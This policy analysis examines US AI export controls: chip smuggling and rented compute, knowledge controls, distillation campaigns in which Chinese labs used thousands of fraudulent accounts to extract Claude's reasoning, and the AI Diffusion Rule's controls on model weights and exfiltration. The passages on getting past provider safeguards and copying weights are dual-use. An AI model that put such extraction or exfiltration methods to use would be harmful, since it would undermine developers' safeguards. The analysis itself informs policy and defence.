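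Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, with a central guess that only a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and arrived at about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results give each other only limited support, because both methods draw on some of the same press reports and the guess about detection ranges from 10% to 80%.

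Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars through a front company. They allege that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China through brokers, including 510 million dollars' worth in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a computing provider in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

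In April 2026 Epoch treated the front company and Megaspeed as unrelated. A new indictment in December tied Megaspeed to the $2.5 billion case, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). The defendant heads a Chinese electronics company, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). If some of the same servers appear in both cases, Epoch counted them twice.

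Another press report points to a higher total. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays a claim that one woman helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. No court has confirmed the number. If it is right, this one network moved more than a third of what Epoch thought all smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

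BIS announced its rule on remote access four days after Huang resigned. The two events may be connected, because *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of renting American chips to Chinese companies. But Morrison Foerster describes parts of the rule as generally anticipated, so the scandal probably did not prompt all of it.

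Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. A sixfold discrepancy in a controlled product is hard to dismiss, although trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

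### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes that Chinese customers could be using much of the capacity that American laboratories do not rent, so it is more an upper limit than a likely amount.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures for the United States narrow the range. If ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwell chips there are B200s, they equal about 137,000 H100s. American data centers supply about 13% of China's remote access, so the total for all countries would be a little over one million H100 equivalents. The estimate for ByteDance is very uncertain, so the true total could be several times higher or lower. Even so, renting has plausibly added computing power equal to half of what China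 has at home. The November 2026 rule is the first serious attempt to limit renting, and there is no evidence yet of its effect.

Chips made in China have added less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's newest large data center, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

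Controls on chipmaking tools and memory explain much of this. Huawei cannot use the newest manufacturing processes, and it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but by then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, including Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025, but developers cannot easily combine different makers' chips in one training run.

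The Chinese government has also made the shortage worse, so American controls do not account for all of it. When Washington allowed limited sales of the H200 in 2026, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it is better than any chip they can get at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that Beijing did this to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers, and that it suggests China does not put the race to build the most powerful AI above every other goal. It could equally be a sign of distrust, since a government that expects Washington to cut off supplies again has good reason to build up its own industry first.

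### Would the gap be smaller without controls?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls are "a cautionary tale, not a template" because, after three years of increasingly strict rules, Chinese models are at or near the frontier and cost much less to use. They think the controls may even have helped China by forcing it to become self-sufficient.

AISI's measurements support the premise, at least for hacking up to early 2026, but the conclusion does not follow, because the gap might have narrowed faster without controls. Chinese developers were also learning from published research and from the answers of American models, which chip controls cannot stop. And the controls were never as strict in practice as on paper. Before April 2025, Nvidia legally sold China almost 18 billion dollars' worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Together with smuggled and rented chips, these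 gave Chinese companies at least as much computing power in total as any leading American developer had in 2024, though it was spread over many companies. The narrowing gap is therefore better evidence against controls with large holes than against controls in general.

Supporters, by contrast, need to show what China would have done with more chips. According to CFR, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would more than double the computing power in the country and provide more than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But nobody knows how much better that computing power would make Chinese models. Beijing's reluctance to let laboratories buy the H200 makes such large sales less likely.

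The most useful evidence is how Chinese buyers behave. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips sell for roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker bought chips for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million. Buyers would not pay so much if they could easily get the same chips legally or if Chinese chips were a good substitute. The American ban on the H20 from April to July 2025 was in effect a small experiment. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the ban, and black-market demand seemed to fall after it ended.

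Engineering estimates support a similar conclusion. Cunningham calculates that training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips but only five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. A laboratory with the Nvidia chips could try nearly ten designs in the time a laboratory with the Huawei chips needs to try one.

Prices and training times show that the controls make AI development in China slower and more expensive. The controls very likely also make Chinese models worse than they would otherwise be, because developers use any extra computing power they can get to run more experiments and train larger models. How much worse is unknown, and the evidence is consistent with a delay of anywhere from a few months to a year or more.

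### Do better algorithms defeat the controls?

Kimi K3 is a good example of how developers can save computing power. Its 2.8 trillion weights include 896 "experts", separate parts of the model that specialize during training. The model uses only 16 of them for each token, so it uses about 4% of its weights at a time. Training would take 27 times as many operations if it used them all. The training run therefore probably took about a quarter of the 10^26 operations that the United States set as the threshold in its January 2025 rule on weights. A limit on computing power that seemed low enough when officials chose it may later prove too high.

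Scarcity probably encourages such designs. Cunningham describes how Meituan built LongCat around the small memory of its chips. But scarcity can't be the main cause, because Google's researchers published models of this kind years before the controls began. American companies also want to save computing power, because it is their largest expense.

Defenders of hardware controls reply that the leaders gain from better algorithms too. If one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, a method that makes every chip three times as useful gives them the equivalent of 300,000 and 30,000, and the ratio is still ten to one. This holds only if both developers learn of the method. American companies benefit from the Chinese habit of publishing models and techniques, while keeping many of their own secret.

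A developer with 10,000 chips can now do things that used to take 30,000, so chip controls can only delay the development of dangerous AI capabilities in China.

A rough estimate of the delay can start from an American developer with ten times its rival's computing power for training. If the amount needed for any given ability falls to a third each year, the rival would match today's American model in about two years, or in about one year if its own computing power also tripled annually. Governments have measured shorter lags, of four to eight months. If the rival's computing power is tripling annually, those lags correspond to an American advantage in computing power of only two to four times.

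The best Chinese developers may have more chips for training than the national totals suggest, since they can concentrate them on a few projects. They may also be catching up without repeating American research, by hiring experienced people, reading papers or training on American models' answers. Stricter chip controls would lengthen the delay if the first explanation is right, but they would not prevent developers from using these other methods.

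## Do controls on knowledge reach the development of models?

A developer short of chips can partly compensate with knowledge, and a description of a useful method may fit in an email. Export law has controlled know-how as well as goods for decades, but it covers know-how for making advanced chips far better than know-how for training models.

### Why the law covers chip designs but few training methods

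The EAR control technology mainly by linking it to a controlled item. Entry 3E001 of the Commerce Control List covers technology for developing or producing listed electronics, including 3A090 chips, so a company needs a license to email the circuit layout of an H100 to Shanghai. The entry covers only "required" technology, meaning the part responsible for an item's reaching the controlled level of performance. The layout of the chip's arithmetic units would qualify, but instructions for packing finished chips into boxes would not.

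No entry on the control list covers language models now that BIS has removed the one for weights. Most know-how about training, such as how to clean data, divide a model among thousands of chips or rescue an unstable training run, is therefore not tied to any listed item. Nor does it count as technology for the "use" of the chips. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, all six together, and a training recipe covers operation at most.

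There are exceptions, but Cremean notes that the existing controls on AI software are narrow and apply to niche, closed-weight products. In January 2020, for example, BIS listed software for training neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. Unpublished know-how that no control list entry describes is also subject to the EAR, so a company generally needs a license to send it to a party on the Entity List or to a weapons program. OpenAI could still legally send its training methods to an ordinary Chinese software company, but doesn't for commercial reasons.

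### Published research

Published information is outside the EAR. A related exclusion protects "fundamental research", which the regulations define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and have not agreed to keep secret for proprietary or national security reasons. The policy goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan. The exclusion applies to company laboratories as well as universities if the researchers intend to publish, and the company may still check a paper for trade secrets first. It does not cover everything that goes into a project, so a university that gives a foreign student controlled technology for an experiment may need a license even if the results will appear in a journal.

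Much of the basic knowledge behind generative AI left the United States through publication. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's language models use, and people in China could read about it without a license.

A license requirement for machine learning papers would be hard to defend in court. Harvard Law Review traces the exclusion for widely disseminated software to First Amendment values, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects even source code. The requirement would also come late, because American companies already keep their most valuable methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. A secret method does not qualify for the exclusion, but most transfers that don't involve a listed item still need no license.

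### Foreign staff and Americans abroad

Companies would also have to keep these secrets from some of their own employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. They also cite the research group MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained in other countries.

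If BIS listed the know-how for training large models, every release of it to a foreign employee could become a deemed export. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would deny most of the laboratories' engineers access to their own best models. That probably overstates the number, because the rule does not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and many engineers born abroad are one or the other. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 engineers, 700 were born abroad, and half of those hold citizenship or a green card. A rule covering all foreign persons would affect 350 engineers, about a third of the staff. A rule limited to Country Group D:5 would affect fewer, but that group includes China, the largest foreign source of top researchers in MacroPolo's data.

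A laboratory would be seriously slowed if it lost even a tenth of its engineers or had to wait months for each license. Engineers who could not get a license would have to move to other work or leave, and those who left would take what they had learned to their next employer, which could easily be a Chinese competitor.

BIS seems to have recognized this problem with chips. Its October 2022 rule left deemed exports out of the new license requirement. A company needs a license to send the design of a 3A090 chip to Shanghai, but it does not need that license to show the design to a Chinese engineer in California. Older entries on the control list still restrict the sharing of some chip know-how within the United States. If the government was unwilling to impose this restriction on chip designers, it would have even less reason to impose it on model developers, whose methods are harder to define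 and easier to rediscover.

Export law is not the main tool against the theft of files. In 2024, for example, federal prosecutors used trade secret law to charge a Google engineer who had copied documents about the company's AI chips and data centers.

The government can also restrict what Americans do abroad. Since October 2022, US persons, who include citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, have needed a license to support chipmaking at China's most advanced factories, even if no American product is involved. The lithography company ASML responded within days by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

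No similar rule exists for models. An American researcher may move to Hangzhou and help design DeepSeek's next model, unless she knows that the work will support a purpose such as a weapons program or a military intelligence service. A general ban would probably need new legislation, because the 2018 act limits BIS's power over US persons to activities that support such purposes. A ban might also achieve little. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

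### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer learn from an American model without hiring anyone or reading a paper. The developer of the new model, the "student", first writes a large number of tasks in an area where it is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for instance by running the teacher's code and keeping only what works. Finally it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

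loss = −Σ log P(next token in the teacher's answer | the task and the tokens so far)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually chose. The loss is zero if the student would have written exactly the same answer with certainty.

Interconnects, an AI newsletter whose author helped build the open American model Olmo 3, points out that this form of distillation is cruder than the original 2015 technique, in which the student model learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible next tokens. A paying customer usually sees only the chosen token, which carries less information. The newsletter prefers the name "synthetic data" and notes that nearly all developers use such data, often from their own larger models.

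The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before the final reply. A student trained on those steps can learn a method rather than just an answer. American companies therefore hide or summarize the reasoning, and much of the contest since has been over access to it.

A teacher model can also grade answers and write training tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's family of models, grade answers against a list of criteria. The student model can then learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, with the grades as its reward. Developers also asked Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for this kind of training.

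### The scale of the campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it said that three Chinese developers had got around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was free-riding on American models, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models.

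The numbers then rose quickly. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about a much larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives still higher figures and attributes new campaigns to a total of seven Chinese laboratories.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
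|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would double-count exchanges. They imply that the campaign either accelerated sharply in June and July or was larger from the start than Anthropic first noticed. The letter's figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day across more than 25,000 accounts, or roughly 26 per account. A busy programmer might have as many, so Anthropic could recognize the campaign only by comparing many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba had nearly three million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, which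 is far more conspicuous.

Some of the exchanges began with customers' requests rather than prompts written for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. It says Moonshot presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did much the same, according to the September report. In these cases the developers used Anthropic's chips to serve their customers, as well as Anthropic's model to train their own models.

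These counts come only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject and has long supported chip controls. The American government supports the general charge, however. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and states that the activity began by late 2024. It also claims that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, which the counts alone cannot establish.

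### How much ability distillation transfers

The best public experiment comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek trained a small Alibaba model, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with R1, a method called distillation. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved 47%. Distillation also used much less computing power.

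But this student was small, and DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning. In an earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues had less success training small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

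Anthropic states that distillation gave "significant uplift" in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. This would matter for export controls because a government could not keep a dangerous ability from being copied just by blocking questions about it. Anthropic has published no figures for either finding, so others cannot judge the size of the effect.

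Interconnects was skeptical of the February disclosure and judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. This seems right, since DeepSeek used five times as many examples to train its small student models. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Interconnects estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of a model's training. Even so, it did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories achieve at those stages. Training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, and working out which answers help is a research problem.

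The newsletter's main argument is that a teacher model's answers cannot replace the attempts a student model generates during reinforcement learning. The best models now learn a great deal from this kind of practice, in which a program or another model scores the student's attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. The argument is sound, but a teacher can still write the practice tasks or grade the attempts, and Anthropic reports both uses.

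The campaigns have also grown since February. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the range that fits Interconnects' estimate. That is at least 75 times the 20 billion tokens in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3. Many of the tokens would be repeated or useless, since programming tools often resend the same files with every request, but even a tenth of them would be a very large dataset.

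Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Training a model like Kimi K3 once on everything Alibaba collected would take between 0.9 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule, could do that in five weeks to three months. Chips limit the work before and after this step much more tightly. Kimi K3's initial training probably took at least about ten times as many operations, and the practice stage also needs computing power.

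### Safeguards, sanctions and bills

In April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed because the administration had promised only to explore such measures, not to take them. According to him, it had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List in June, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

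Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, confirms that no laboratory had been added to the list for distillation by mid-October. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, still argues for such listings and for H.R. 8283, a House bill she calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. She expects the two measures to give the United States time to develop its models safely.

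Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would bar anyone from sending it American chips, software or unpublished know-how without a license. It would do less to stop distillation, partly because lawyers dispute whether answering a customer's question counts as an export, and partly because the laboratories already use false names to get around Anthropic's refusal to serve them. A listing would work mainly as a punishment, and it would most affect companies with business in the United States. Anthropic noted in its letter that Alibaba's shares trade in New York.

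Other proposals restrict the use of finished models. A provision in the Senate's defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Chinese developers would lose some customers, but the provision would not keep any American knowledge from them.

Uren doubts that the government can do much, because laboratories are only some of the customers in a large gray market. Chinese students, professors and programmers also buy access to Claude through intermediaries, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Access is so cheap partly because the intermediaries record the conversations and sell them to model developers. A laboratory that stopped questioning Claude could still buy millions of its answers.

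The companies' own defenses seem to have had more effect. Zhou describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced by October 2026, including limits on editing past conversations and a system that detects bulk extraction. Anthropic says the safeguards cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, with false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. It also admits to lost revenue and possible disruption for legitimate users.

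The three security agencies recommend that providers go further and subtly alter their answers to requests they confidently identify as malicious distillation, without telling the user (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). This could damage a student model, because its developer would not know which answers were bad. It is also risky for honest customers. Someone who loses an account by mistake can complain, but an engineer who receives a subtly wrong answer may use it.

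By late November there was evidence that the safeguards had slowed Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Z.AI who say the company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of them partly blamed the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a similar account from Moonshot that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had switched to distilling other American models.

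The sources are anonymous, and AI companies often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. Still, if distillation contributed almost nothing, Moonshot would have had little reason to look for new teacher models. Distillation may well be more important than Interconnects suggested in February, at least for these two companies. However, Z.AI released a smaller model that same week, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three times its size.

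### Could knowledge controls replace the others?

Controls on know-how work best when the knowledge takes years of practice to acquire and is of little use without rare equipment, as in an advanced chip factory. Even an experienced engineer can do little with a recipe for a lithography machine that her employer cannot buy. Someone who knows how to train a language model needs only chips and data, and can test what she remembers on a small cluster within days. A license requirement for training methods would therefore delay their spread less than a similar requirement delays chipmaking, while restricting far more of the people American laboratories depend on.

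The safeguards against distillation slowed Moonshot's work. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing all its rented computing power abroad would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or longer. According to Constantin, that would push its next model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027. This comparison of the two kinds of control is not quite fair, because a complete loss of access is more severe than tighter safeguards. But Moonshot could replace Claude with Google's and Meta's models, and it has no equally quick replacement for its chips.

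Secrecy about methods and better defenses against distillation are still worth having because they preserve some of the advantage that chip controls create. They could plausibly add months to an American lead. Companies can do most of this themselves, while the government helps them share information about fraudulent accounts and prosecutes theft. Coordination matters because a safeguard at Anthropic achieves little if the developer it blocks can use Gemini instead.

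Adding training know-how to the export control list would not have stopped the distillation campaigns, because no engineer disclosed a method and no document left the country. Restricting who could use a hosted model and how much of its reasoning they could see did slow Moonshot and Z.AI.

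## How would a control on model weights work?

A Chinese developer with a copy of Claude's weights could run the model on its own chips, remove the safeguards and keep it permanently, without needing thousands of false accounts to learn from it. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the only full export rule yet written to prevent this. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It mostly concerns chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List. BIS never enforced the rule, so its practical effects are unknown. Anyone writing a later control on weights would still have to decide, as BIS did, who may receive them, how to count the computation used in training and how to treat open models.

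### Who could receive weights

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending them to any other country, even Canada, required a license. But companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, qualified for a license exception. They could receive weights anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5, as long as the storage site met certain security conditions. License applications to send weights to companies headquartered elsewhere faced a presumption of denial.

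Poland was not on the list, so BIS would almost certainly have refused to let a Polish company store an Anthropic model in Warsaw. Anthropic could still have copied the same model to an American company's data center there without a license. A Polish bank could also have used the model over the internet, because the rule put no new restrictions on hosted models.

BIS justified this strictness by pointing to how easily weights spread. A terrorist group that obtained them even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently, because nobody could recall the copies. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it thought controlling smaller models would be ineffective. Companies already stored those models all over the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones.

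The "E" in 4E091 marks the weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign engineer in California could have been a deemed export. BIS avoided most of this problem by exempting permanent, regular employees of any nationality at companies from the listed places. Showing the weights to foreign interns or short-term contractors would probably still have required a license.

### Models trained on American chips

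BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad, if the chips they used were subject to American export controls. It did this by extending the foreign direct product rule, treating a data center as a kind of factory with the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product.

The rule would have had odd results. Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi trained a large closed-weight model on Nvidia chips. It could have sent the weights to a British bank in London under the license exception if the bank's storage was secure enough. But the exception depended on where the recipient's parent company was based, so the company would have needed an American license to send the weights to its own London office, and it probably would not have received one. BIS would also have had trouble detecting violations, because sending a file leaves no customs record. In principle, the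 rule also covered closed models that Chinese companies trained on Nvidia chips in China, but those companies would have been very unlikely to apply for an American license to move their own models.

For companies that rent out chips, BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a seller to ask questions. It applied when a provider helped train a model above the limit for a customer from outside the listed places. The provider had to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad, and then apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the effect as a restriction on renting computing power to Chinese developers, and argues that withdrawing the rule reopened this gap in the controls.

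The red flag applied to data centers in the United States, which BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover. A Chinese company could have trained a model in Virginia but would have needed a license to send the weights to China. The requirement would have affected few Chinese models. Kimi K3 probably took less than a quarter of the threshold of 10^26 operations, and it would have been exempt anyway because Moonshot published its weights.

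### Counting operations

A control like this depends on counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and BIS included the method in the control list entry. Its example is a single neural network layer with N weights. Processing one piece of data takes 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is 6 × N × D, which is also the formula used for the Kimi K3 estimate.

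For a model that uses 400 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25. That is 4% below the limit, so the developer could send the weights to any country without a license under 4E091. If the model trained on 42 trillion tokens instead, the developer would need a license, although no customer could tell the two models apart. Later training also counts toward the total, so the developer could cross the limit months after the main run by fine-tuning the model for programmers.

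BIS also accounted for distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train that model. For example, suppose a small model was trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished answers from a model with unpublished weights that was trained with 2 × 10^26. The small model would count as having used more than 2 × 10^26 operations.

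This was a sensible way to stop developers from passing on a large model's abilities in a small file, but it would have been difficult to apply. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so the student model's developer would have needed that figure from the teacher model's developer. The one-tenth limit is also generous, since Alibaba's campaign against Claude yielded perhaps 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 4% to 11% of a 35-trillion-token training run. Read literally, the provision would also count the practice answers that a model generates for itself during reinforcement learning, a growing part of training.

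### Why BIS left out open-weight models

4E091 exempted published weights, whatever the size of the model. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies build products such as translation tools on these models, and independent researchers use them to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks. The exemption followed BIS's general practice for published information and avoided a dispute over the First Amendment.

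It also gave developers an incentive to publish their weights. A developer that wanted to send its weights to one customer in Brazil would probably have been refused a license, but it could have published them for everyone, including the Chinese military, without applying for one. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid a license application, but a developer that was undecided about publishing would have had one more reason to do it.

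A company that adapted an open-weight model and kept the result private was exempt if it added no more than a fixed number of operations or a quarter of those used in the original training, whichever was greater. The fixed number is 2 × 10^25 in the preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation itself, which is what binds companies. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, the company could add 5 × 10^25 and still send its version abroad freely.

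BIS also promised not to require licenses for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would steal what they could download. But the entry as written did not exempt all such models. It exempted a closed model only if its training took fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. BIS specified that this threshold should not fall as methods improved, but it would have had to rise above 10^26 to exempt any model the entry controlled. Kimi K3, at about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, would not have raised it that far. An inefficiently trained closed model that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations could therefore have remained under control even if Kimi K3 was better at everything.

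### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

A threshold based on training compute lets developers know months ahead whether a model will need a license, because they set a budget for computing power before training begins. It also doesn't require anyone to agree on a test of dangerous abilities or wait for its results. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, because more of it produces better models when the design stays the same. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they became available.

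Model designs change, however. xAI's Grok 3 probably passed 10^26 training operations in early 2025, and few people would now call it dangerous. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used far fewer, yet it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A 10^26 threshold would have covered Grok 3 but not Kimi K3, even if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private.

Training after the main run can also change a model greatly while using little computing power. DeepSeek reported that it turned its V3 model into R1, which reasons before it answers, with about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 had taken. The score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%. BIS counted the operations used in this later training, but that hardly helps when so few operations can change a model this much.

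The threshold does not count the computing power that a model uses to answer questions. If Kimi K3 has a one-in-ten chance of completing the network attack each time, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At the test's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. It would cost around $2,600 at the prices and utilization assumed earlier for rented H100s. The test's ten attempts are too few to measure the odds accurately, and a real network might have defenders who notice the first attempt, but someone who has the weights can keep trying.

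Training compute is also harder for outsiders to measure than for developers. To identify models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI looked at which companies had enough hardware and which lesser-known models scored as well as models known to exceed that threshold. This works less well as methods improve, because newer models can reach the same scores with less compute. A regulator that doubted a company's figure would need the company's training records.

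For the same reason, nobody has an exact count of the models that now pass 10^26. Epoch AI projected about ten by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. The number is probably in the dozens by now if one counts each release separately. At 40% utilization, the chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days, and SpaceX's AI business, the smallest of the five American developers compared earlier, would need about five days. The threshold covered only a coming generation of models in early 2025, but by the end of 2026 it would cover most flagship models from the leading American companies, including some that newer models have overtaken.

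Training compute would still be useful as a first filter for deciding which models the government should examine more closely. If it were the only criterion for a license, it would cover too many outdated models and miss too many capable small ones.

### Licenses and thieves

A license requirement restrains companies that obey the law, but it does little to stop a spy from copying weights from a server, which was already a crime. The AI Diffusion Rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting who held copies and requiring those holders to protect them.

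Limiting copies is worthwhile because leaks can start with people who received a model legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum without having to hack into Meta.

The security conditions for storing model weights abroad were stricter than those most companies set for their customers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation's text, lists them. Data centers had to meet the government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Weights had to stay on machines that held no other organization's data. Operators had to screen staff for ties to the governments and militaries of the D:5 countries, guard the site around the clock and build server rooms without windows.

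One condition dealt directly with copying by requiring the operator to set and enforce a maximum rate at which data could leave through each connection to the weights. If that rate would let the whole model out within six months, the connection had to run through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A closed model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each, could be copied out in six months at about 180 kilobytes a second, or in about six hours over an ordinary gigabit office connection. The limit would give the operator time to notice a theft. But a busy chatbot sends out more than 180 kilobytes of text a second in normal use, so its operator would have to rely on the narrow interface.

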